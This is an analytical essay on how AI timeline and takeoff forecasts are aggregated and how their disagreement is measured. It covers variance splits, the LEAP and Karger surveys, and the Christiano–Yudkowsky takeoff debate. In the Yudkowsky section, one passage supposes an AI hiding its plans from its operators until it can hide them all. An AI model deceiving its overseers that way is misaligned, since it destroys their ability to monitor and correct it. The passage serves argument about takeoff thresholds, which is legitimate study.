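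Variance can be a very poor measure of disagreement when it is calculated from the dates themselves. If 99 people name 2040 and one names a date a million years later, the standard deviation is about 99,500 years, although 99% of the panel agree. And a forecaster who gives any probability to "never" has no finite mean date. An analyst can avoid both problems by comparing probabilities at fixed dates, or by asking for dates assuming the milestone arrives before some cutoff, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with 2100.

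### Disagreement between whole distributions

Variance also doesn't measure disagreement about anything other than the mean. Two forecasters might both center their distributions on 2060, one with a standard deviation of 2 years and the other with 12. The formula gives them a disagreement of zero, even though only the first is nearly certain that the milestone will arrive within five years of 2060.

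Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives a more general measure. It starts with a way of measuring the distance between two outcomes, such as the number of years between two dates. The uncertainty of a distribution is half the expected distance between two independent draws from it. The *divergence* d(F, G) between two forecasters' distributions is the expected distance between a draw from F and a draw from G, minus the uncertainty of each. Disagreement in a panel is then a weighted sum over all pairs of forecasters:

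D = Σ wᵢwⱼ d(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), counting each pair once.

For a wide range of distance measures, the pool's uncertainty equals the average uncertainty of its members plus D. With squared distance, this is the variance formula. For the forecasters at 2030 and 2045, the divergence is 15², or 225, and multiplying it by both weights, each one half, gives 56.25 again.

With unsquared distance in years, the calculation corresponds to the continuous ranked probability score, a common score for forecasts. This version also reflects differences in spread, and it gives faraway dates less influence than squared distance does. The table compares the two versions for pairs of normal distributions.

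| Two equally weighted forecasters | Disagreement's share of the variance | Disagreement's share, using distance in years |
|---|---|---|
| Means 2030 and 2045, both with a standard deviation of 2 | 93% | 74% |
| Both 2037.5, both with a standard deviation of 7.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Both 2060, with standard deviations of 2 and 12 | 0% | 10% |

A statement such as "half of the spread is disagreement" therefore depends on the measure. Both columns are valid, but a panel with a few very late dates will seem more divided in the variance column.

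Krüger also proved that the pool's score is better than the members' average score by exactly D, whatever date turns out to be right. Suppose the milestone arrives in 2030, the middle of the earlier forecaster's range. On the score measured in years, where lower is better, that forecaster gets about 0.5 and the later one about 13.9, an average of 7.2. The pool gets 4.0, which is better than that average by D, or 3.2 years, but far worse than the earlier forecaster's score.

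### When disagreement makes a pool too wide

The earlier result that pools of calibrated forecasts are too wide says nothing about how much too wide they are. Knüppel and Krüger, in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, worked this out for the variance. Their argument begins with an identity that holds whatever happens:

average squared error of the forecasters = squared error of their average date + disagreement.

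Suppose each forecaster's variance equals, over many forecasts, their average squared error. Then, by the identity, the average date's expected squared error is the forecasters' average variance minus the expected disagreement. The linear pool's expected variance is that average plus the expected disagreement, so it overstates the average date's squared error by twice the expected disagreement.

In the earlier example of two forecasters who each know one of two independent influences on an arrival date, suppose that each influence has a standard deviation of 5 years. Each forecaster correctly reports a variance of 25 for the influence they don't know. Their disagreement adds 12.5 on average, so the pool's variance averages 37.5. The expected squared error of their average date is only 12.5, so the pool's variance is three times what it should be.

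Knüppel and Krüger suggest moving all the distributions to the pool's mean before averaging them, which removes the disagreement term. In the example, this lowers the variance to 25, still twice what it should be. The adjustment improved forecasts of inflation, but it could seriously distort forecasts of AI dates. It would merge the forecasts centered on 2030 and 2045 into a single peak with a standard deviation of 2 years around 2037.5, a period that both forecasters consider very unlikely.

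Those two forecasters can't satisfy the assumption behind the correction. Their disagreement is 56.25, so by the identity their average squared error will be at least 56.25 no matter when the milestone arrives, yet each claims a variance of 4. At least one is badly overconfident, and the pool's extra width compensates for that. Knüppel and Krüger note that the bias shrinks, and may reverse, when the individual variances are too small.

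The identity also provides a rough test for overconfidence. If forecasters' variances are unbiased, expected disagreement can't exceed their average variance, because the squared error of the average date can't be negative. So if disagreement regularly accounts for more than half of a pool's variance, that is a sign that the forecasters are overconfident.

A rise in disagreement also does not necessarily mean that the combined forecast has become less reliable. Knüppel and Krüger proved that, under strict conditions including normal distributions and the best possible weights, disagreement is uncorrelated with the squared error of the average forecast.

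### An even split in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has applied the variance formula to AI forecasts. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) reported the first three rounds. The respondents included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

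For many quantities, the experts gave a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to each set of answers if the quantity had both an upper and a lower limit, and a gamma distribution if it had only one. They then combined the distributions in a weighted linear pool. Across all the questions that let experts give a range, within-forecaster uncertainty accounted for 49% of the pool's variance and disagreement between forecasters for 51%.

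The raw answers support the same conclusion without any fitted curves. One question asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The middle half of the experts' median forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own middle range, from the median 25th percentile to the median 75th, was 9% to 28%, so the typical expert was about as unsure of the answer as the experts were divided over it. With fitted curves, 53% of the variance was within forecasters and 47% was between them.

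The split between disagreement and experts' own uncertainty varied by question, and disagreement's share did not consistently grow for later dates. On work hours, it rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030. On the fraction of new drug sales that would come from AI-discovered drugs, disagreement's share fell from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040.

By the test above, 51% is slightly more than unbiased forecasters should produce. This weakly suggests that the experts' ranges are too narrow. Murphy and colleagues warn that their distributions may be unreliable where they extrapolate beyond the 25th and 75th percentiles, and variance is sensitive to those tails. The 51% also summarizes questions on very different scales, while the test concerns average squared errors. Still, if the experts are overconfident, removing the disagreement from their pool would make the overconfidence worse.

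The 49/51 split is weaker evidence about AGI dates than it may seem, because it describes quantities at fixed dates, such as work hours in 2030. It also leaves out questions for which experts gave only a probability. One such question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less, and a quarter said 81% or more.

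### A dispute about speed that looks like a dispute about dates

Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will reach human level in 2029, but one expects superintelligence a year later and the other expects it to take 16 years. If a survey asks only when superintelligence will arrive, they answer 2030 and 2045. If each forecast has a standard deviation of 2 years, disagreement accounts for 93% of the pooled variance, as before. An analyst would naturally conclude that the forecasters disagree about when takeoff will start, when in fact they disagree only about how long it will last.

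Another pair might both expect a one-year takeoff, one starting in 2029 and the other in 2044. Their dates for superintelligence are also 2030 and 2045, so every measure described here gives the same result for both pairs. The divergence between the distributions is the same too, so using more of each distribution would not distinguish the pairs.

Differences can also cancel out. If one forecaster expects human-level AI in 2028 and a 12-year takeoff, and another expects it in 2039 and a takeoff of one year, both name 2040 for superintelligence. The measured disagreement is zero. In general, if S is a forecaster's mean starting date and G is the mean gap that follows, the variance of their final dates across the panel is

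Var(S + G) = Var(S) + Var(G) + 2 Cov(S, G).

A survey of final dates gives only the total on the left. In this last example, Var(S) and Var(G) are both 30.25, and the covariance term is −60.5.

Subtracting one published date from another doesn't reliably show how long a gap forecasters expect, so surveys need to ask about the gap directly. The original analysis of ESPAI put the median date for automating all tasks at 2047 and for automating all occupations at 2116. Adamczewski points out that the two definitions describe nearly the same achievement and that the 69-year difference comes mainly from how the survey framed it, so the difference shouldn't be read as a forecast of a very slow takeoff.

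To separate disputes about dates from disputes about speed, a survey has to ask about duration. It could ask each expert for a 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile for the number of years between human-level AI and superintelligence, as LEAP already does for other quantities. The variance formula would then apply directly to that gap. Separate questions can change where the disagreement appears to lie. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) traced experts' disagreement about economic effects mainly to what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less to how fast AI would progress.

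Separate answers about the start and the gap would still not show how an expert thinks the two are related, so the survey would also need a conditional question or complete trajectories. Krüger's measure can handle such answers because it applies to several quantities at once, given a suitable distance between outcomes. It would then count two experts as disagreeing if one expected early takeoffs to be fast and the other expected them to be slow, even if both gave the same distribution of starting dates and the same distribution of gaps.

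## What forecasts say when rapid AI progress is assumed

Forecasts of the economy in 2050 depend both on how fast people expect AI to improve and on what they think better AI will do. A conditional forecast separates the two by assuming that AI reaches a stated level by a stated date. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues collected both overall and conditional forecasts from the same people. If most of a panel believes that highly capable AI would make growth jump, the conditional forecasts should show this even if the overall average hides it.

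The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the invited economists and AI experts completed it, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than the group as a whole. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and continent lowered their median growth forecast for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress, from 4.0% to 3.5%.

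### Three levels of AI in 2030

The survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days, and driverless taxis can go wherever human drivers can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, autonomous AI researchers do years of work in months or days, and AI agents can run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. All three scenarios describe what AI can do reliably and affordably, whether or not anyone uses it.

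On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The other groups' averages for rapid progress ranged from 12.6% among superforecasters to 18.1% among the public.

Respondents then forecast annual US economic growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They gave a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, but only a 50th percentile for the other two scenarios. The table shows the 50th-percentile forecasts for 2045–2049.

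| Group | Median overall forecast | Median under rapid progress | Middle half of answers under rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% |

The economists' overall forecast was also 2.5% for 2025–2029, barely above the 2.4% of the previous five years. It was still higher than eight of the nine forecasts by government agencies, banks and other bodies that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

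A 14% chance of an explosion barely moves a forecaster's overall median. The overall forecasts are therefore consistent with almost any belief about the rapid scenario, and the conditional forecasts are much more informative about it.

Those conditional forecasts are fairly moderate. Growth of 3.5% would still be below the US average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973. No group's median came near the 30% growth that Tom Davidson and others have discussed. The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably. Some also pointed to the time it takes to build power plants and data centers. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of the study, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth.

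### Where the extremes go

Assuming rapid progress made the forecasts less certain as well as higher. In the economists' pooled distribution for growth in 2025–2029, the middle 80% ran from 0.7% to 4.6% overall and from 1.2% to 6.4% under rapid progress. The standard deviation rose from 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points for 2025–2029 and from 2.2 to 2.7 points for 2045–2049.

Forecasts of labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, also spread out. The rate is now about 62%, and the economists' median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress was 55%. But their pooled distribution gives about a one-in-seven chance that the rate will be below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

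The main published figures show less of this, because the researchers took the median of everyone's 10th percentiles, then separately of the 50th and 90th. For economists' growth forecasts in 2045–2049 under rapid progress, these medians are 1.0%, 3.5% and 7.0%. The last figure is what a typical economist considers a high outcome. A quarter of the economists gave a 90th percentile of 10% or more, but the median would be the same however far above 10% they went.

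The 50th percentiles have the same problem. Sixteen of 66 economists forecast growth of at least 5% for 2025–2029 under rapid progress. If all 16 had answered 30% instead, the published median would still have been 3.3%.

Karger and colleagues chose this rule because they regard individual answers as noisy estimates whose errors should cancel, the same reasoning that supports quantile averaging. Under rapid progress, taking separate medians gives economists an 80% range of 1.2% to 5.5% for 2025–2029, only somewhat narrower than the pool's.

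The pool keeps the disagreement but loses extreme forecasts in another way. The researchers *winsorized* the pool, counting any growth rate above 10% as 10%, to stop a few very high forecasts from dominating the variance. An expert certain of 30% growth would have the same effect as one certain of 10%. In a panel where nine people expect 3% growth and one expects 30%, the cap would reduce the standard deviation from 8.1 points to 2.1. Some experts forecast growth well above 10%, so the published standard deviations probably understate how much the forecasts widen under rapid progress.

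The charts show how much probability lies beyond the cap. For 2045–2049, it rises from 0.9% in the economists' overall pool to 5.0% under rapid progress, and from 1.4% to 10.4% for the AI experts. The charts don't show whether these people had growth of 11% or 50% in mind. They also group together everything below zero, so a mild recession looks the same as the end of the economy. Some respondents had considered an outcome that extreme, including one economist who wrote that humanity might lose control of rapidly improving AI and that this could destroy most of civilization.

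### Two economies in one median

Taking the median of each indicator separately also hides which forecasts came from the same person. Under rapid progress, the superforecasters' median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 54.6%, a substantial decline but one that looks manageable. The ten who forecast growth of at least 5% for 2025–2029 in the same scenario had a median participation forecast of 30%, compared with 59% for the 22 who expected slower growth.

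The economists were divided in a similar way, though less sharply. Those who expected fast growth gave a median forecast of 46.6% for labor force participation, compared with 58% for the rest. The groups are small, and only 15 economists expected fast growth, but the results suggest that a minority expects a very different economy. The overall medians show only slightly higher growth and slightly fewer workers.

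The survey therefore supports part of the complaint about averages. The overall median is moderate, but the conditional forecasts range much more widely, and the summary methods reduce the influence of the most dramatic ones. However, most of the economists don't forecast an explosion even when they assume AI that can outperform the best human workers, so averaging can't be hiding a shared belief in a jump.

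Explosive growth was a minority view among the AI experts too. Three-quarters of them saw at most a 10% chance that growth in 2045–2049 would exceed 15.9% a year under rapid progress. Paul Christiano's doubling test requires about 19% a year even for a slow takeoff.

These forecasts could still be too cautious. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey prominently displayed past economic data, which may have pulled answers toward historical rates, and that the rapid scenario may fall short of what the most bullish people in the AI industry expect. Someone who expects AI to go far beyond that scenario by 2030 might forecast much faster growth than the panel did, even if they agree with the panel about the scenario's effects.

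### Disagreement about AI or about economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters who expect small economic effects and those who expect enormous ones would largely agree if they assumed the same AI capabilities.

To test this, Karger and colleagues extended the variance formula to separate scenarios as well as forecasters. They fitted a normal distribution to each person's growth forecasts and compared the rapid scenario with the slow and moderate scenarios combined. The economists' forecasts for 2045–2049 gave the following result.

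| Source of the variance in growth forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects contributes roughly 65 times as much to the variance in economists' forecasts as disagreement about the pace of AI, contrary to Cunningham's view. But about 80% of the variance comes from individual economists' own uncertainty rather than disagreement between them, compared with about half across LEAP's questions. Disagreement accounts for more of the variance in forecasts of labor force participation in 2050, at 40% among economists and 62% among AI experts. Nearly all of that disagreement is again about the effects of AI.

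Simpler comparisons support this conclusion. Among economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability, the median forecast for overall growth in 2045–2049 was 3.0%, compared with 2.5% among the others. LEAP also ran a shortened version of the survey in February 2026. The median probability economists gave to rapid progress was 20%, twice as high as in the main survey, but their median forecast for overall growth in 2025–2029 was the same, at 2.5%. The two surveys sampled different people, so the higher probability may not mean that economists had changed their minds.

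The tiny share for disagreement about pace needs careful interpretation, though. Let pᵢ be the probability that economist *i* gives to rapid progress, and let G be the gap between the panel's mean growth forecasts for the rapid scenario and for the other two combined. The variance due to disagreement about pace is then

Var(pᵢ) × G².

The published figures imply that G, the growth that rapid progress is expected to add, is about 1.4 percentage points, and that the economists' probabilities of rapid progress have a standard deviation of about 8 points. Their different views on pace therefore shift expected growth by only about 0.1 points (1.4 × 0.08). If they all agreed that rapid progress would add 27 points to growth, the same disagreement would shift it by about 2.2 points. Views on pace matter little to this panel's growth forecasts because the panel expects pace to have little effect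 on growth. Cunningham could still be right about people who agree that highly capable AI would cause explosive growth.

Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also makes disagreement about pace look smaller than it is. The economists were especially divided over the slow scenario; a quarter of them gave it a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The calculation counts any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. But the correction would probably be small. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were 2.0% and 2.8%, so moving the slow scenario's probability from 17% to 60% changes expected growth by about a third of a percentage point. The economists' disagreement about growth within scenarios has a standard deviation of nearly a full point.

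Karger and colleagues also raise the concern that two people might imagine different kinds of AI for the same scenario, since each scenario combines progress in research, creative work and robotics. The written explanations suggested the problem was limited, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

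The researchers excluded anyone whose overall and rapid forecasts implied a negative variance for the remaining scenarios, which is impossible. For growth in 2045–2049, this removed about 16% of the economists. Some of them may have contradicted themselves, but a consistent forecaster who believes in an unlikely jump could also fail the check.

Suppose an economist gives 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 1%, 2.5% and 4% for overall growth, thinks rapid progress has a 9% chance, and expects it to bring 10% growth. These answers are consistent because the whole rapid scenario fits above the 90th percentile. But the procedure would drop this economist, because a normal distribution fitted to those percentiles has a variance of only about 1.4, while a 9% chance of growth 7.5 points above the mean contributes about 5 by itself. The researchers recognize that a badly fitting distribution can cause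 such failures, but they don't report how many exclusions it caused.

### Probabilities or shares of a panel

LEAP had used the same three scenarios before, and its results caused an argument in November 2025. Survey respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the state of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the average answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

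Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected first to the choice of scenarios. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher, so people who expected AI to stagnate had no scenario that matched their view. Bouchard thought the list might also raise everyone's expectations. As evidence that wording matters, Bouchard cited an earlier survey by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and were shown examples of rare events.

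Bouchard later also objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is expected to win 55% of the vote may have a far higher than 55% chance of winning the election.

Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied in a personal capacity that "best matching" covered progress slower than the slow scenario, and that the question was never meant to explore extreme outcomes. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy agreed that the results should include the words "best matching", but defended presenting the results as probabilities. The institute can check a forecast of what a panel will decide, so it can reward accuracy.

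Bouchard reports that by early December the institute had gone further and reworded the result to state that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

That change was justified. Someone who is certain that AI in 2030 will fall halfway between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that the panel will split evenly between them, should answer 50% for rapid progress despite having no doubt about what AI will be like. Someone who thinks it equally likely that everyone or no one on the panel will choose the rapid scenario could also answer 50%, by averaging the two outcomes. The same answer can therefore reflect a share of the panel or a probability, and readers can confuse the two, as they can with a consensus curve.

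Karger and colleagues avoided this confusion in their survey by asking for the probability that each scenario would be a future panel's most common choice. The economists' 14.0% is therefore the probability that the panel will favor that scenario, which doesn't require every detail of it to come true. But Bouchard's objection still applies, because the slow scenario is unchanged. The survey also showed respondents LEAP's preliminary averages of 29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3%, which could have influenced them. The economists' average for moderate progress was within a percentage point of the figure they saw, though they gave rapid progress a much lower probability.

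### The missing fifteen years

The scenarios in both surveys describe AI only at the end of 2030. Like any fixed-date forecast, they don't specify how AI develops before then, and neither survey's scenario question covers how long the change will take.

The growth questions leave an even larger gap. The earlier forecast covers the five years up to the start of 2030, ending nearly a year before the date the scenarios describe. The later one begins in 2045. If growth jumps once AI reaches the rapid level, most of the takeoff could happen in the fifteen years between the two forecasts. Karger and colleagues chart the economy's size through 2050, but they fill in the missing growth rates by drawing a straight line between the two forecasts, so the chart's smooth path through the 2030s comes from their assumption rather than from respondents.

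The economists' median forecast of 3.5% annual growth for 2045–2049 would fit an economy that grew tenfold in the 2030s and then slowed to that rate just as well as one that never grew faster. Averaging over five years could also make a jump look smaller even if it fell within one of the forecast periods. For example, four years of 2.5% growth followed by one year of 20% average 5.8% a year.

Few of the economists probably expected a boom that the median hides, because their written explanations cite slow adoption and long construction times, which would also hold back growth in the 2030s. That possibility is harder to rule out for the AI experts who expected much faster growth. A survey could test for it by asking for the highest growth rate the economy will reach in any single year before 2050. People who expected the same boom in different years would then give the same answer, so the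 boom would still show in the median.

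## Forecasts, models and records of takeoff speed

Better survey questions would show what people believe about takeoff speed, but not whether they are right. The evidence on takeoff speed itself is mostly arguments and models, plus a limited record of how AI and earlier technologies have developed.

### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one. Christiano adds that the slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much, with growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If so, world economic growth won't go from 3% a year to 3,000% without spending some time at 30%, and the most powerful systems will appear in a world that AI has already radically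 changed.

The doubling test turns this into a prediction: world output will complete a four-year doubling before any one-year doubling starts.

Christiano thinks the best argument for a sudden takeoff is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but only humans build reactors and spacecraft, which suggests that a small improvement in design can produce an enormous gain in power. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science. Human technological power was a side effect of traits that helped individuals reproduce, and side effects can change abruptly. AI companies select directly for usefulness, so each generation should be somewhat more useful than the one before.

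Christiano answers other arguments for a fast takeoff in a similar way. If a powerful AI could improve itself quickly, a weaker one would exist earlier and could improve itself more slowly. If training a much larger model would produce a leap, someone will probably have trained a medium-sized one first. He grants that technology doesn't always develop gradually and names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

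As a rough check, AI Impacts applied the same four-to-one ratio to longer periods of world economic history, looking for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The 300 years after 1300 nearly qualify. Output doubled in that time and hadn't doubled over the previous 1,200 years, but it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output also shrank between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery.

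### Yudkowsky's case for an abrupt one

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answers Christiano's essay passage by passage. He accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but doubts that it will matter much. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, an almost identical pile of uranium and graphite produced hardly any power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, used mostly existing methods but still broke the trend in Go-playing ability. Chimpanzees have, by Yudkowsky's estimate, at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world.

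Yudkowsky also argues that steady gains in ability can have sudden effects because the world contains thresholds. An AI that could hide only 95% of its plans from its operators would have a reason not to act until it could hide all of them. Useful abilities can run into thresholds too. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and regulators account for most of the remaining delay, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. He therefore expects economic growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI can get around such obstacles. In his main scenario, the economy grows by 5% a year and then everyone dies within seconds, without annual growth ever reaching 30% or 3,000%.

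Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from the same facts about chimpanzees. Humans evolved from apes through relatively few genetic changes, yet they could master chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics, none of which had existed in their ancestors' environment. He concludes that some small changes in design must bring very broad gains in ability. He thinks Christiano has simply assumed that AI developers won't find such a change until weaker systems have spread through the economy.

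The two could agree about every point on a chart of AI capability and still disagree about takeoff, because their main disagreement is about how much an AI just short of the most powerful kind can do in the world. Yudkowsky's examples show that thresholds exist, but they are a poor guide to how common thresholds are, since he chose them for being dramatic. His position is also hard to test in advance. He guarantees that people will be able to look back and find earlier systems that foreshadowed the final one, whatever happens, so finding such systems now doesn't count against his view.

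Christiano has given about a 30% chance that the world will fail the doubling test, but only a 10 to 20% chance of the kind of world Yudkowsky describes, so a failed test would not prove Yudkowsky right.

### What else affects the doubling test

The result of the test depends partly on how quickly AI spreads through the economy. In the hypothetical economy from *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, an AI sector grows tenfold every year from 0.1% of output, and the first one-year doubling begins early in the third year. Total output grows by only about 26% in the four years before that, so this counts as a fast takeoff, although the AI sector never departs from its trend. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more broadly that people rely too much on world output to measure either the date or the speed of takeoff, and recommends at least attaching warnings to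 it.

Arrival dates also affect the result. If the first one-year doubling begins in December 2028, a four-year doubling has to start by December 2024 to finish before it. If the world economy grows 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, it would then have to grow about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 to complete that doubling. Someone who expects explosive growth that soon therefore almost has to predict a fast takeoff under this test, even if they expect AI itself to improve smoothly. People use the test to separate views about speed from views about dates, but it still partly mixes the two.

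### Two inferences that fail

A smooth consensus curve doesn't show that takeoff will be slow. If a hundred people expect a sudden takeoff, as Yudkowsky does, but name different years, their combined forecast can have much the same slope as that of a hundred people who expect a gradual takeoff, as Christiano does.

It would be just as wrong to conclude from jumps in individual forecasts that takeoff will be fast. Sometimes the jump comes from the way the question is asked, because anyone certain of a milestone's date will draw a vertical line, even if they expect AI to progress slowly towards it.

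Forecasts of an abrupt takeoff are evidence that one will happen only to the extent that the forecasters know something about how takeoff would go. If fifty people formed their view by reading the same scenario, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to fifty. Looking at individual forecasts corrects a mistake about what the forecasters think, but someone still has to judge their reasons.

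### A model with both dates in every run

The AI Futures Project's model spells out one set of reasons in equations. Its December 2025 version tracks five main milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Make all human AI researchers redundant |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the project's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median one |
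| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The model first extends METR's time-horizon trend to the point where coding is fully automated. It plots the trend against *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. The trend can bend downward if the supply of chips or money slows, or upward as AI speeds up the research.

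Once AI does all the coding, the main limit is *research taste*, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. An AI with better taste gets more out of each experiment and so helps build an AI with better taste still. Meanwhile, good ideas become harder to find. Whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends largely on which effect is stronger.

AI Futures Project summarizes this contest with a ratio, *b*. Suppose that after research is fully automated, only taste improves, with no additional chips. If the first doubling of AI's research speed-up takes time *d* and each later doubling takes *b* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

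d × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b).

With a first doubling of three months and *b* at 0.7, ten doublings take about 10 months. With *b* at 1.2, they take about six and a half years. (In practice, progress would slow as AI approached the limits of intelligence, and the formula ignores this.)

With Eli Lifland's settings, the median value of *b* is 1.2, so taste alone doesn't sustain an explosion at the median. But *b* is below 1 in 38% of runs, and below 0.7 in 17%. The runs below 1 have a feedback loop that a single run with median settings wouldn't show. The slower runs don't necessarily stall, because the full model also includes a growing supply of chips.

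The modellers can measure the time from an automated coder to superintelligence in each run. The next table gives the results, along with Lifland's view after he allows for what the model leaves out.

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| More than 3 years, or never | 57% | 40% |

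Lifland shortened the model's takeoff forecast mainly because the model omits the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. But he had moved the forecast arrival date later, from the model's median of late 2030 to mid-2032. A single adjustment for how optimistic the model is could not have produced both changes.

Early takeoffs in the model also tend to be fast. Among runs that produce a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a *b* below 0.7, about twice the overall share. A superhuman coder is a slightly more demanding milestone than an automated coder. The pattern is partly built in, because the modellers assumed that AIs which quickly get better at coding also tend to get better at research taste. Kokotajlo was not sure that the correlation was right. He suggested that if the milestone comes late, huge numbers of chips will have accumulated and takeoff could be extremely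 fast.

Besides the 2026 change that allowed for training time, Brendan Halstead gave a quarter of the runs a minimum takeoff of six months to cover unforeseen delays. The group also clarified that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that governments or companies might choose.

All of these percentages rest on judgment. Only some of the model's settings come from data, and Kokotajlo trusted its forecasts of takeoff speed less than its forecasts of dates. In December 2025 he expected little new evidence about speed over the following year, and he thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than better estimates of the settings.

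### Why two median dates don't give the median gap

News reports usually quote such forecasts as median dates. The gap between the median date for an automated coder and the median date for superintelligence is not necessarily the median length of takeoff, though subtracting the average dates does give the average length.

Suppose takeoff is equally likely to start in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and equally likely to last 1, 3 or 15 years. The combined forecast depends on which start date goes with which length.

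| Start | End, if early takeoffs are fast | End, if early takeoffs are slow |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2029 (1 year) | 2043 (15 years) |
| 2032 | 2035 (3 years) | 2035 (3 years) |
| 2040 | 2055 (15 years) | 2041 (1 year) |
| Median: 2032 | Median: 2035 | Median: 2041 |

The median takeoff lasts three years in both cases, but subtracting the median start date from the median end date gives three years if early takeoffs are fast and nine if they are slow. Other combinations give a result that is too short. If the takeoff that starts in 2028 lasts three years, the one that starts in 2032 lasts one year and the one that starts in 2040 lasts fifteen, the median dates are one year apart.

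Subtracting one median from the other gives the right answer when later starts always go with longer takeoffs. They tend to in the AI Futures model, so the error may be modest there, but it would be larger if Kokotajlo's suspicion about late takeoffs is correct. The two medians alone don't show which case applies.

Quoting the median gap would be better, but it would still leave out the range of possible outcomes. In the model's output with Lifland's settings, the median takeoff lasts more than three years, but there is about a one-in-four chance that takeoff lasts less than one. A government might prepare very differently for those two possibilities.

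### Asking for a duration

Forecasters can also estimate durations directly. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson assumes that AGI arrives by 2100 and estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of tasks to being able to automate all of them. His estimates depend on which tasks he counts.

| Tasks counted | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
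|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tasks across the world economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| AI research and development | 10% | 30% | 70% |

He also gave about a 10% chance that the economy-wide transition would take less than three months, though he called this figure especially shaky. The first row is faster because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy. He expects that by the time AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work, it will already be doing more than a fifth of AI research, and progress will have sped up. The same person's median for the same process can therefore be three years or well over three, depending on the starting point.

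Davidson's median takeoff time is short for a view that many people would have called "slow takeoff". *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of takeoff to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but would still be terrible to ski down.

Metaculus has a question based on Christiano's doubling test. The test concerns which of two events comes first, so disagreement about dates can't obscure the answer. A question about how long takeoff will last has the same advantage, but averaging the answers would still hide a split between people who expect six months and people who expect ten years.

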